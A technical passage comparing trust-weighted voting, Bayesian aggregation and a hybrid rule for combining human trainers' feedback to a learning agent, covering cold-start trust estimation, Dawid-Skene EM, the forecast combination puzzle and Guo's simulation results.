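| The trainers' real accuracies | Trust-weighted voting | Bayesian aggregation |
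|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 55% | 74% |
| All 0.7 | 78% | 62% |

In the first row, the prior is correct and Bayesian aggregation wins by 19 percentage points. In the second row, it loses by 16 because it reverses the votes of every trainer who happened to get the one checked question wrong. The half-vote in trust-weighted voting helps here because it acts like an assumption that every trainer is better than chance.

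Bayesian aggregation can make the same assumption through its prior. With α = 7 and β = 3, a newcomer has a trust of 0.7, and one wrong answer lowers it to 0.64, which still gives a positive weight of 0.56. In the second row of the table, Bayesian aggregation would then follow the majority and be right 78% of the time, the same as voting. So voting's advantage in this example comes from a badly chosen base rate, not from adding instead of multiplying.

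### Two small experiments

Berend and Kontorovich compared their rules in simulations with five trainers, all with records of the same length, and averaged each result over 100,000 trials. They chose a small group because even simple majority vote does well in a large group of mildly competent trainers.

One experiment used the accuracies at which the linear rule falls furthest behind the optimum. With very short records, the linear rule still beat raw log-odds weights, but the log-odds rule with a uniform prior beat both. The raw log-odds weights overtook the linear rule at about 13 answers per trainer.

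In the other experiment, they drew new trainer accuracies for every trial, uniformly between 0 and 1. Raw log-odds weights needed about 60 answers per trainer to overtake the linear rule, which surprised the authors. Infinite weights are a likely reason. A trainer gets one when their record is entirely right or entirely wrong, and if two infinite weights conflict, the decision counts as an error. One in seven trainers has such a record after 13 questions, but only about one in thirty does after 60. The rule with the prior did best at every record length, as it had to, because the trainers came from exactly the distribution it assumed.

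The experiments support a limited version of the claim that voting is steadier at the start. If the system uses raw records, linear weights beat log-odds weights for the first dozen or few dozen answers. If it uses a suitable prior, log-odds weights are better from the start. Neither experiment tested trust-weighted voting without the subtraction.

### When trust is right on average

Bai and colleagues do not specify where the trust values come from. They call trust unbiased if the trainers assigned a given trust value have that accuracy on average. For example, some trainers assigned 0.7 may have an accuracy of 0.6 and others 0.8, but the average across all trainers assigned 0.7 must be 0.7.

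The first theorem, "Stability of Correctness", is that if trust estimates are right on average, so is the system's calculation of its own decision accuracy. Suppose Ana's trust is 0.9 but her accuracy is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. Bayesian aggregation follows her whenever she disagrees with Ben and Cleo, so it is right 80% or 100% of the time, which averages to the 90% the system calculated. This works for any group because, with trust held constant, decision accuracy changes linearly with each trainer's accuracy. Overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly, however large, as long as they are independent between trainers.

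Being right about one's own accuracy isn't the same as being accurate. The second theorem, "Stability of Optimality", limits how far the system falls short of one that knows the true accuracies. Let A be the decision accuracy calculated from the trust values τ, and suppose that no trainer's accuracy is further than δ from their trust. Bai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{1-A}{2}\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{1-\tau_i}$$

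Their running example has four trainers with trust values of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, for which A is 0.845. If each value may be off by 0.05, the sum is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.13, or about 0.74, and the loss is at most 0.155/2 × 0.74, or 0.057. A tighter but less readable version of the formula gives 0.050. Both bounds are much too pessimistic here. The loss is largest when each trainer's accuracy is at one end of its range, and checking all sixteen combinations gives an average loss of only 0.006.

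In the simulations, the gap hardly changed with the number of trainers and shrank to zero as the range of error narrowed. During cold start, however, that range is wide. For a trainer with accuracy 0.7, the standard error of k/m falls to 0.05 only after 84 checked answers. If the four accuracies could be as far below the trust values as 1 is above them, the tighter formula would limit the loss to 14.5 percentage points. But the system is right 84.5% of the time, so even a perfect rule could gain only 15.5 points. The theorem is therefore reassuring for systems with good trust values, but its bound is almost uninformative for the first few answers.

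The premise also fails more easily than the word "unbiased" suggests. The raw estimate k/m is unbiased in the ordinary statistical sense, since a trainer with accuracy 0.7 scores 70% on average. Bai and colleagues' result requires the reverse, that trainers who score 90% have an average accuracy of 0.9. If fifty trainers all have accuracy 0.7 and answer ten questions each, about seven of them will get nine or ten right by luck, and the system will overrate them by trusting them at 0.9 or more. A prior that fits the pool removes this bias by pulling high scores back towards the average.

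### Overrated and underrated trainers

Averages don't show which mistakes do the damage, so Bai and colleagues also hold the accuracies constant and vary the trust in one trainer at a time. Decisions flip only at certain thresholds, so decision accuracy changes in steps. It is highest over a range of trust values that always contains the trainer's true accuracy, and it falls in steps on both sides of that range.

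Decision accuracy changes in steps as the trust assigned to a trainer changes. The best of their four trainers has a true accuracy of 0.8, and any trust between 0.66 and 0.82 gives a decision accuracy of 0.845. Decision accuracy falls slightly, to 0.839, when trust is above 0.82, and to 0.800 above 0.91, where this trainer outvotes the other three. It falls to 0.816 when trust is below 0.66 and to 0.765 below 0.54. The best range is wide, but the trainer's true accuracy is near the top of it, so overestimating it by just 0.03 is enough to lower decision accuracy.

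From plots like this, Bai and colleagues conclude that overestimating a trainer usually does more harm than underestimating them by the same amount. They have no proof, but their explanation is that a trainer with high trust influences many decisions, while one with low trust matters only when the vote is close. For these four trainers, voting and Bayesian aggregation make identical decisions when trust is correct, which makes it possible to compare how errors in trust affect each rule.

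| Error in trust | Trust-weighted voting | Bayesian aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Best trainer (0.8) gets 0.97 | 0.839 | 0.800 |
| Weakest trainer (0.6) gets 0.97 | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Best trainer (0.8) gets 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Weakest trainer (0.6) gets 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

Both rules lose the same amount when trust is underestimated, but Bayesian aggregation loses more when trust is overestimated. Under Bayesian aggregation, an estimated trust of 0.97 lets the weakest trainer overrule the other three, which can't happen under trust-weighted voting because one vote never outweighs three others with a combined trust above 1. This limit on the damage from a single overrated trainer is voting's most solid theoretical advantage.

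Its value depends on how the trainer came to be overrated. With raw estimates, a trainer who is right 60% of the time has a 60% chance of getting an infinite weight after the first question. With a uniform prior, the same trainer would need 28 right answers in a row to overrule the other three, which happens less than once in a million attempts. A prior therefore makes bad luck with checked answers a minor danger. Systematic errors remain a serious one, for example when the system learns trust without ground truth and rewards trainers for agreeing with its own mistakes.

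Bai and colleagues ignore trainers whose trust is below ½ instead of reversing their votes. If the system reversed these votes, a malicious trainer who knew this could start answering truthfully, and each right answer would become a vote for the wrong one.

### Trainers who make the same mistakes

Berend and Kontorovich require the votes to be independent conditional on the right answer. Good trainers can agree often, because they are often right, without violating this condition. It fails when one trainer's mistake makes another trainer more likely to make the same mistake.

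In an extreme case, one person with an accuracy of 0.7 controls three accounts and disagrees with an independent trainer whose accuracy is 0.9. Voting gives the three accounts a total weight of 2.1 against 0.9, so it follows them. Bayesian aggregation multiplies their odds to get 12.7 to 1, against 9 to 1, and follows them too. Across all questions, both rules are therefore right 70% of the time, when following the independent trainer would make them right 90% of the time. If Bayesian aggregation counts the three accounts as one, their odds fall to 2.3 to 1, and it gives the independent trainer's answer a 79% chance of being right.

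Trust-weighted voting goes wrong with fewer copies than Bayesian aggregation does. Under voting, two copies with an accuracy of 0.7 beat a trainer at 0.9, by 1.4 to 0.9, but Bayesian aggregation still follows the better trainer. If the copied person has an accuracy of 0.6, two copies are still enough to beat that trainer under voting, while six are needed under Bayesian aggregation. So dependence between weak trainers is, if anything, an argument against voting. The drawback of Bayesian aggregation is false confidence. If ten copies at 0.7 are the only voters, it gives their answer a probability of 99.98%, and any system that uses this number as a reward or as evidence about other trainers will give it far too much weight.

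### Why plain averages often beat estimated weights

Economists met a similar problem when combining forecasts. A weighted average that favours the more accurate forecasters should in theory beat a plain average, but the plain average is often more accurate in practice, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. They support this with a small simulation and a new look at an earlier study of economic forecasts.

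*The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, explains why a plain average can beat a weighted average whose weights are estimated. Suppose two forecasts, y₁ and y₂, are unbiased, and the weight w on the first is estimated from separate data. The combined forecast then has a variance that is Var(w) × Var(y₁ − y₂) higher than if w were fixed at its mean. A plain average doesn't have this extra term because its weights are fixed. If w equals the best weight on average, the extra term is larger than the gain from better weights whenever the standard error of w exceeds the distance between the best weight and ½. For two independent forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight is 0.6, so the plain average is better if the standard error is above 0.1. If w is estimated from the same data as the forecasts, the combined forecast may also be biased.

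Claeskens and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a million repetitions, estimating the weights from thirty observations each time. Compared with a plain average, the estimated optimal weights increased the error variance by 3 to 4% when the two forecasts were about equally good, and reduced it by up to about 15% when they differed a lot.

The comparison with trainers is limited because a small error in a forecasting weight always changes the forecast a little, whereas a small error in trust usually changes no decision. But the main lesson still applies. If the trainers are about equally good, a system with short records will mostly find differences that aren't there. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which optimal weights did little better than equal ones when accuracies followed a bell curve, and the advantage depended on how widely the accuracies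 varied. In such a group, voting loses little by nearly ignoring trust. Bayesian aggregation can get the same protection from a prior that concentrates on the accuracies people in the group are likely to have.

The forecasting results give less reason to model dependence. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations between forecasters' errors when estimating weights, and in the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues this removed nearly all of the loss for forecasts of similar quality. Including correlations means estimating more quantities, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit. Fifty trainers form 1,225 pairs. If each trainer answers one question in ten, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues, both members of a given pair will have answered only about ten of the first thousand questions, far too few to tell copying from ordinary agreement.

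## Learning trust when the right answer is never revealed

The results on short records assume that somebody has checked a trainer's earlier answers. In Guo and colleagues' setting nobody does, so the system scores trainers against its own decisions. It combines the votes on a question into one answer, raises its trust in the trainers who gave that answer, lowers its trust in the others, and applies the new trust values to the next question. If most decisions are right, each trainer's trust value moves towards that trainer's accuracy, but early mistakes can compound.

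### Trust as a count of agreements

Guo models trust with subjective logic, a method that records how much evidence lies behind an estimate. For each trainer, the system keeps a running total *a* of evidence that the trainer is right and a total *b* of evidence that the trainer is wrong. Both start at zero. They give three quantities that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{a}{a+b+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{b}{a+b+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{a+b+2}$$

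Trust is the belief plus a part of the uncertainty, and the base rate η sets the size of that part:

$$\tau = \text{belief} + \eta \times \text{uncertainty} = \frac{a+2\eta}{a+b+2}$$

A newcomer has an uncertainty of 1, so their trust equals the base rate. A trainer with six agreements and two disagreements has a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, their trust is 0.7, slightly below their raw agreement rate of 0.75. The 2 in the formula gives the base rate the same weight as two answers.

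The uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence, not its quality. After 98 full units of evidence it is 0.02, even if every decision behind that evidence was wrong. A low uncertainty therefore means that the system has graded a trainer many times, but the grades may still be wrong.

### The cautious update

With an answer key, each answer would add 1 to *a* or to *b*. Without one, Guo makes the step smaller when the decision is doubtful. The step is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers:

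$$i = |P(\text{good}) - P(\text{bad})|$$

The system adds *i* to *a* for every trainer who gave the winning answer and to *b* for every trainer who gave the other one. For a decision at 0.9 to 0.1, *i* is 0.8, and for an even split it is 0.

In the maze vote, the two methods update trust in opposite directions from the same three votes. Bayesian aggregation gives Ana's answer, "good", a probability of 0.8, so the step is 0.6, Ana gains trust, and Ben and Cleo lose it. Trust-weighted voting picks "bad", which has a share of 0.57 against 0.43 for "good", so the step is 0.14, Ben and Cleo gain trust, and Ana loses it.

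The small step slows learning but doesn't change the value that trust approaches. Suppose a trainer always sides with the winning answer, and that answer always has a probability of only 0.55 of being right. Each decision adds 0.1 to *a* and nothing to *b*, so with a base rate of 0.5, trust reaches 0.9 after 80 decisions and keeps rising towards 1. Yet the system's own probabilities imply that this trainer is right 55% of the time. Adding 0.55 to *a* and 0.45 to *b* after each decision would move trust towards 0.55 instead.

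A trainer who is the only one to answer a question also earns trust, even though the answer is compared only with itself and gives no evidence of the trainer's reliability. If the trainer has a trust of 0.7, Bayesian aggregation accepts the answer with a probability of 0.7 and credits the trainer with 0.4. Voting gives the answer a vote share of 1 and credits the trainer with a full point.

The caution also wears off at different speeds. The table shows the step after a four-to-one vote among five equally trusted trainers.

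| Trust in every trainer | Step under trust-weighted voting | Step under Bayesian aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.997 |

Voting uses the same step size throughout, whereas the step in Bayesian aggregation grows with trust. A Bayesian system that has come to trust its trainers too much therefore updates almost as if it had been given the correct answers.

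### A deadlock at one half

The zero in the first row prevents the system from ever learning anything. Guo sets the base rate to 0.5 when there is no prior knowledge, so every trainer's odds start at 1 to 1. Multiplying them gives 1 to 1 again, so both answers have a probability of 0.5 whatever the votes are, even if fifty trainers all say "good". The cautious step is then zero, *a* and *b* stay at zero, and trust is still 0.5 when the next question arrives. The system therefore chooses every reward at random.

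Trust-weighted voting avoids this because every newcomer has half a vote. If two newcomers say "good" and one says "bad", the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the step is 1/3. Trust rises to 0.57 for the majority and falls to 0.43 for the dissenter. The hybrid rule starts the same way, since it relies on voting alone when there is no evidence.

The deadlock occurs only when all the trainers are new. A new trainer among established ones has no influence on Bayesian decisions at first, but the system can grade the newcomer against the decisions that the others' votes produce. Unequal prior probabilities also end the deadlock, but the prior then determines who gains trust first. If only one in four of the agent's actions is the best, the first Bayesian decision is "bad" with a probability of 0.75 regardless of the votes, and the trainers who voted "bad" gain trust.

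All of this follows from the formulas, and Guo does not discuss it. In the thesis, Bayesian aggregation with the cautious update serves as a baseline and reaches average decision accuracies of 75% to 83%, so it can't have stayed at chance. But the thesis gives no separate starting trust for this baseline. The printed algorithm sets *a* and *b* to zero, which leads to the deadlock at the stated base rate, so the experiments must have differed from the printed method in some way. This matters for the 2022 claim because the starting value largely determines how Bayesian aggregation behaves during cold start.

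### One coin toss can invert every decision

Full steps of 1 would keep trust changing, but starting from a base rate of 0.5, they create a worse problem. Suppose the right answer is "yes" on each of four questions. On the first, two trainers vote "yes" and one votes "no". Bayesian aggregation produces a tie, a coin flip settles it as "no", and the system grades everyone against that answer.

| Question | Votes | Trust before the vote | Probability of "yes" | Decision |
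|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, no | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 | no (coin toss) |
| 2 | yes, yes, yes | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.33 | no |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.10 | no |
| 4 | yes, yes, yes | 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 0.04 | no |

On the second question, all three trainers are right, but the system overrules them. It counts this as another mistake by each of them, so its trust in them falls further each time this happens, and it becomes more confident in overruling them.

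This can happen even without the third trainer's dissent. If all three had said "yes" to the first question and the coin had still landed on "no", each would have a trust of 1/3, and the next unanimous "yes" would get a probability of 0.11.

A system that starts with a trust of 0.5 and breaks ties at random is right exactly half the time on average, however good its trainers are. Suppose two runs have the same votes, but the first coin toss gives "yes" in one and "no" in the other. After the first question, everyone's *a* and *b* are swapped between the runs, so each trust value τ in one run is 1 − τ in the other. That reverses the next decision, which swaps the evidence again, and this repeats for every later question. Any later tie is another fair coin toss. One run is therefore right wherever the other is wrong. Guo reports 74% to 81% for Bayesian aggregation with a simple count of agreements,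 so that baseline can't have started this way either.

None of this can happen when voting weights are positive. Guo's formula keeps trust above zero, so under trust-weighted voting a unanimous answer always has a share of 1 and wins, even if the system's trust estimates are wrong.

### The mirror image

The two runs are symmetrical because votes alone cannot distinguish a set of right answers from its opposite. Suppose three trainers each have an accuracy of 0.9 and the right answer is "yes". Each says "yes" with probability 0.9. If their accuracy is instead 0.1 and the right answer is "no", each still says "yes" with probability 0.9. Provided both answers are equally likely beforehand, swapping all the right answers and replacing every accuracy *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the probability of every possible set of votes unchanged, so collecting more votes does not help.

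The system therefore needs some outside information. If three quarters of the agent's actions are known not to be the best, the mirrored explanation, in which three quarters are the best, no longer fits. The information can also be a few known answers or an assumption about the trainers. Guo and colleagues, for example, assume that more than half of the trainers do better than random guessing. But a base rate of 0.5 doesn't include that assumption in the calculation, so the Bayesian formula treats good and bad crowds alike.

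### Choosing the base rate

Putting that assumption into the base rate removes both problems. If every newcomer starts with the same trust above 0.5, such as 0.7, every vote has the same positive log-odds weight, so the first Bayesian decisions are identical to a simple majority vote.

The base rate affects how confident the system is. When two newcomers say "yes" and one says "no", the cautious step is 0.1 if the base rate is 0.55, 0.4 if it is 0.7, and 0.8 if it is 0.9. Setting the base rate too high therefore makes the cautious step almost as large as the full step.

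The number of answers the base rate is worth also matters, and in Guo's formula it is worth two. If a newcomer with a trust of 0.7 disagrees with one decision, a full step lowers their trust to 0.47, and Bayesian aggregation will reverse their next vote. The cautious step of 0.4 lowers it only to 0.58. A base rate worth ten answers, as in the example with checked answers, prevents the reversal even with a full step. Guo sets the base rate at 0.5 to avoid trusting or distrusting anybody too much, but allows other values where there is reasonable prior knowledge. A designer who recruits people to judge an agent surely has reasonable prior knowledge that they will do better than a coin toss, and 0.5 is a poor way to express caution under Bayesian aggregation.

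The assumption fails when the crowd is usually wrong, which can happen even if most trainers are competent. Three trainers with an accuracy of 0.55 and two saboteurs with 0.05 satisfy the condition that more than half beat random guessing, but their majority is right only 21% of the time. All five may also misunderstand the task in the same way. The system then learns to trust the people who are wrong, and Guo warns that malicious trainers can sabotage later decisions. For this reason, Guo excludes groups with an average accuracy of 0.5 or less when comparing the two rules under unreliable trust.

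Trust-weighted voting does not protect against such a crowd, because it also starts by following the majority. It distorts the votes of honest dissenters somewhat less than Bayesian aggregation, which may come to count those votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

### Agreement as a poor substitute for accuracy

Even a good start doesn't guarantee that trust will approach accuracy. With full steps, trust settles at the share of decisions in which a trainer was on the winning side. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and the majority decides, Ana is outvoted in 18% of decisions, and Ben and Cleo in 24% each. Their trust values therefore settle at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. This underrates Ana and greatly overrates Ben and Cleo, because the system lowers its trust in Ana whenever the other two make the same mistake. Bayesian aggregation with these values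 also follows the majority, so decision accuracy stays at 79%, although 90% is possible.

Voting can't leave this state if all three trust values lie between 0.5 and 1, because the majority then always wins. Bayesian aggregation can leave it, but the new state may be better or worse. If Ana's trust becomes high enough for her to decide alone, every decision matches her answer, so her trust tends towards 1 and the system is right 90% of the time. Ben's trust can also become high enough for him to decide alone. While he does, his trust rises towards 1, Ana's moves towards 0.58 (the share of questions on which the two agree), and the system is right 60% of the time.

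Ben can outweigh Ana and Cleo together after only four questions. With full steps and a base rate of 0.7 that counts as ten answers, if Ana and Cleo are each outvoted twice, his odds are 3.7 to 1 and theirs combined are 3.2 to 1. A few unanimous votes may still let them overtake him, but his advantage grows with time. Voting is steadier here, with 79% accuracy every time, while Bayesian aggregation with this update can end up anywhere from 60% to 90%.

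### Estimating answers and accuracies together

The lock-in happens because the system treats each decision as settled. Guo's method for selecting trainers partly avoids this. After each new decision, it recomputes the answers to the old questions with the current trust values and replaces the old evidence with the new. Guo compares this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for estimating quantities that depend on each other.

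The classic use of EM on this problem is the Dawid-Skene model, proposed in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. In its full form, each trainer has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer they might give for each right answer. The simplest form gives each trainer one accuracy, like the trust values here. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the one-coin model and calls the version with separate accuracies for "good" and "bad" the two-coin model. All these forms assume that, given the right answer, trainers make mistakes independently of one another.

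In the one-coin case the method runs as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each trainer's accuracy as the share of their answers that match. Once the answers have probabilities, take the average probability that the trainer's answers are right.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these accuracies to recompute the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

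The third step is Bayesian aggregation, and *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that a fitted Dawid-Skene model amounts to a weighted voting rule. Unlike Guo's method, the model obtains trust by revising its estimates of all answers and all accuracies together, counting an answer with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 right and 0.3 wrong.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this is enough to stop the method from always following the majority. Suppose there are enough questions that every pattern of votes occurs at its expected frequency. The first estimates of their accuracy are again 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. For five rounds, the method picks Ben and Cleo's answer whenever both oppose Ana, but the probability it gives that answer falls from 0.69 to 0.50. In the sixth round it switches to Ana's answer, and the estimates continue towards the true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

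It may seem odd that the votes contain this information without an answer key. The explanation is that two trainers' rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement equals (2*p* − 1) for one multiplied by (2*p* − 1) for the other. This difference is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.04 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

$$(2p_{\text{Ana}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

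Ana's accuracy is therefore 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the sign of the square root. This is the mirror image again, and starting from majority votes selects the version in which the crowd is mostly right. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes this start as the more natural and commonly used one. It also takes less computation than the spectral methods that some researchers prefer, which extract a first estimate from the pattern of agreements. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proposes a rough estimate of this kind as the starting point for EM. The start can matter beyond the choice of sign, because EM finds only a locally optimal solution.

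During cold start, the agreement rates are still too noisy for this to work. Ben and Cleo agree on 52% of questions, compared with 50% for people who guess, and both must answer about 2,500 questions before the standard error falls to half of that difference. At first, the basic method is even more brittle than Guo's. After a single question with the votes "yes", "yes" and "no", it estimates accuracies of 1, 1 and 0. These make the majority answer certain, so further iterations change nothing. Putting a prior on the accuracies prevents this, just as it does with checked answers. The full model needs even more data, because with three possible answers it has six numbers to estimate per trainer, while the one-coin model has one. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets.

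With only two trainers, there is one agreement rate from which to estimate two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used Dawid-Skene to merge the labels that two language models gave to about 35,000 code comments. In one labelling task with six categories, the table of the two models' joint answers has 35 free numbers, but the full Dawid-Skene model has 65 to estimate. The labels alone therefore can't determine how reliable each language model is, so the estimates must also depend on the starting values or some outside information.

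A learning agent also needs its reward immediately. A batch method can correct its tenth answer after 500 questions, but by then the agent has been acting on the wrong one. The correction improves the trust estimates, though it helps the agent only if the system also corrects the old reward.

### Test questions as anchors

The most direct way to calibrate trust in trainers is to include questions with known answers. Guo lists this as one remedy for trust estimates that have gone wrong, along with recruiting several highly accurate trainers and using prior information about the trainers.

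A few test questions are enough to tell whether a group of trainers is better or worse than chance. Suppose five trainers agree with each other as often as people with an accuracy of 0.7 would, so that either all of them have an accuracy of 0.7 or all have an accuracy of 0.3. If each trainer answers three test questions, the majority of the fifteen checked answers will point to the correct alternative 95% of the time. Measuring each trainer's accuracy with a standard error of 0.05 would take 84 checked answers per trainer, or 420 in total. A designer with few test questions should therefore use them to establish that the group is better than chance, and leave the differences between trainers to later evidence.

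The tests help most at the start. In the inverted example above, the system can recover if all three trainers answer test questions correctly, with each answer counting as one full piece of evidence. A unanimous "yes" wins again after two tests if there have been two ordinary questions, but only after twenty tests if there have been twenty, because the system has been collecting false evidence at the same rate. A batch method with the same test answers could reverse the old decisions instead of outweighing them.

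Asking more people at the start is an alternative to test questions that needs no known answers. In Guo's experiments on choosing trainers, one variant consults all thirty trainers for the first ten questions and then becomes selective. If each trainer is right 70% of the time, the majority of thirty is right about 99% of the time, compared with 84% for five, so almost all of the first grades are correct. But this only works if the crowd is better than chance, whereas test questions would also reveal a crowd that isn't.

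Testing trainers on questions with known answers also biases the trust estimates. The easiest such questions to write concern obvious cases, such as an agent about to step off a cliff, and nearly every trainer gets those right. A system that applies the resulting trust values to difficult questions will overrate everyone, which harms Bayesian aggregation more than trust-weighted voting.

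## Simulated trainers answering a stream of questions

In a simulation, researchers set each trainer's true accuracy and know the right answer to every question, so they can measure decision accuracy exactly even if the system never sees the answers. Guo compared trust-weighted voting with the Bayesian rule in two kinds of simulation. In one, both rules received ready-made trust values that improved step by step from random to correct. In the other, the system had to learn trust from its own decisions over 1,000 questions. Trust-weighted voting did better when trust was random, and its results varied less between repeated runs when the system learned trust. But Guo didn't measure the first few dozen questions separately in either simulation, and much of the Bayesian rule's trouble disappears when questions have three possible answers instead of two.

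### Trust that starts out random

The ready-made trust values belong to 50 trainers, whose true accuracies come from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3. Each trainer has a true accuracy p and also gets a random number r between 0 and 1. The trust in that trainer is

$$\tau = r + (p - r)\,\frac{d}{100}$$

where d rises from 0 to 99 in steps of 1. At 0 the trust value is pure noise, and at 99 it almost equals the accuracy. At every step, the two rules combine the votes on 10,000 questions, with five trainers answering each question on average. Voting generally wins when d is small, and Bayesian aggregation wins when d is large. Guo designed the hybrid rule on the strength of this result.

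At d = 0, a trust of τ is as likely as 1 − τ, as in the coin-toss example in the previous section, so Bayesian aggregation is right exactly half the time on average, however good the trainers are. Voting keeps every weight positive, so random trust only adds some noise to what is basically a majority vote. The table gives the decision accuracy when exactly five trainers answer.

| Average accuracy of the trainers | Bayesian aggregation, random trust | Trust-weighted voting, random trust | Simple majority vote |
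|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 66% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 90% | 94% |

Random trust is a poor model of cold start, though. A system that has no information about its trainers would normally give them all the same trust. In this simulation, one trainer in five starts with a trust above 0.9 or below 0.1, without any evidence to justify it. Under Guo's own trust formula, with a base rate of 0.5, a newcomer needs eight full agreements in a row to reach 0.9. Random trust also violates the assumption in Bai and colleagues' theorems that trust is right on average, because the trainers at 0.9 are no more accurate as a group than the trainers at 0.1. The gap in the table disappears if every newcomer gets the same trust above one half.

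The experiment also can't show when to switch from voting to Bayesian aggregation, because d doesn't correspond to a number of answers. At d = 50, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.7 can have a trust anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85, and Bayesian aggregation has a 30% chance of reversing this trainer's votes. From d = 72 onwards, the trust in this trainer is always above one half. No number of past answers produces errors of this shape, so a designer can't convert "voting wins until d = 50" into "use voting for the first 200 questions". The experiment does support the claim that voting loses less when trust contains large errors unrelated to accuracy.

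### How fast the hybrid rule leaves voting

The hybrid rule takes a weighted average of the Bayesian probability and the voting share V:

$$P(\text{good}) = (1-\bar{u})\,P_{\text{Bayes}}(\text{good}) + \bar{u}\,V(\text{good})$$

Here ū is the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered the question. A trainer's uncertainty is 2 / (evidence + 2), so the weight of voting falls quickly at first and slowly later. Each trainer answers one question in ten. If all trainers gather evidence at the same rate, the weight falls as follows.

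| Evidence per trainer | Weight of voting | Questions needed if every answer counts in full | Questions needed if every answer counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 20% | 80 | 160 |
| 18 | 10% | 180 | 360 |

The full-count column gives minimum values because Guo's cautious steps are smaller. In *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making*, a short paper on the same method, Guo (2023) writes the uncertainty as 2/(α + β), where α and β count the evidence for and against a trainer. The stated maximum is 1, so α and β must add up to 2 before any evidence arrives, and the pace is therefore the same.

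As the maze vote showed, Bayesian aggregation can decide the outcome while voting still has considerable weight, even after only two past answers per trainer. Suppose one trainer has agreed with both of two earlier decisions, and two others have each agreed with one and disagreed with one. Their trust values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and each has an uncertainty of 0.5. If the first trainer says "good" and the other two say "bad", voting gives "good" a share of 43% and Bayesian aggregation gives it 75%. The hybrid rule averages these to 59% and picks "good", whereas voting alone would pick "bad".

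When a new trainer answers a question, the rule goes back to relying more on voting for all the answers to that question, including those from established trainers. If four trainers with 18 points of evidence answer alongside one newcomer, the average uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.28. The Bayesian part then loses a fifth of its weight, even though the four established trainers' trust values are as well founded as before. Applying each trainer's own uncertainty to that trainer's vote would avoid this.

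### The question-answering test of 2022

To test the hybrid rule with learned trust, Guo and colleagues had a system answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions in sequence with the help of 50 simulated trainers. They varied the trainers' average accuracy from 0.51 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the standard deviation of their accuracies (the "spread") from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They ran each of the 300 resulting settings 100 times and compared the hybrid rule with Bayesian aggregation, trust-weighted voting and simple majority vote.

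The hybrid rule had the best decision accuracy in almost every setting. Voting was slightly better only when all trainers were identical and their accuracy was below 0.75. Of 900 statistical comparisons between the hybrid rule and a rival, 487 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The other 413 provide little evidence about which rule is better, because in many of the settings the trainers were so accurate that every rule was nearly always right.

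A spread of 0.5 is extreme for accuracies, which must lie between 0 and 1. The simulation draws them from an extended rectified Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in which values above 1 become 1 and values below 0 become 0. At a spread of 0.5, averaged over all the means, about 32% of trainers are always right and 7% are always wrong. A system that could identify these trainers could easily answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, since most questions get at least one answer from such a trainer. Real groups of trainers rarely look like this, so the middle spreads are probably more informative.

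### The thesis results at each spread

Guo repeated the test in the thesis with 1,000 runs per setting and combined the hybrid rule, Bayesian aggregation and trust-weighted voting with full and cautious steps. Guo calls the version with full steps the Beta model. The table shows the average decision accuracy over all 50 means, followed by the standard deviation.

| Spread | Hybrid, cautious | Hybrid, full | Bayesian, cautious | Bayesian, full | Voting, cautious | Voting, full |
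|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 ± 0.002 | 0.802 ± 0.003 | 0.754 ± 0.014 | 0.742 ± 0.018 | 0.829 ± 0.002 | 0.828 ± 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 ± 0.003 | 0.821 ± 0.004 | 0.770 ± 0.017 | 0.757 ± 0.020 | 0.836 ± 0.003 | 0.836 (misprint) |
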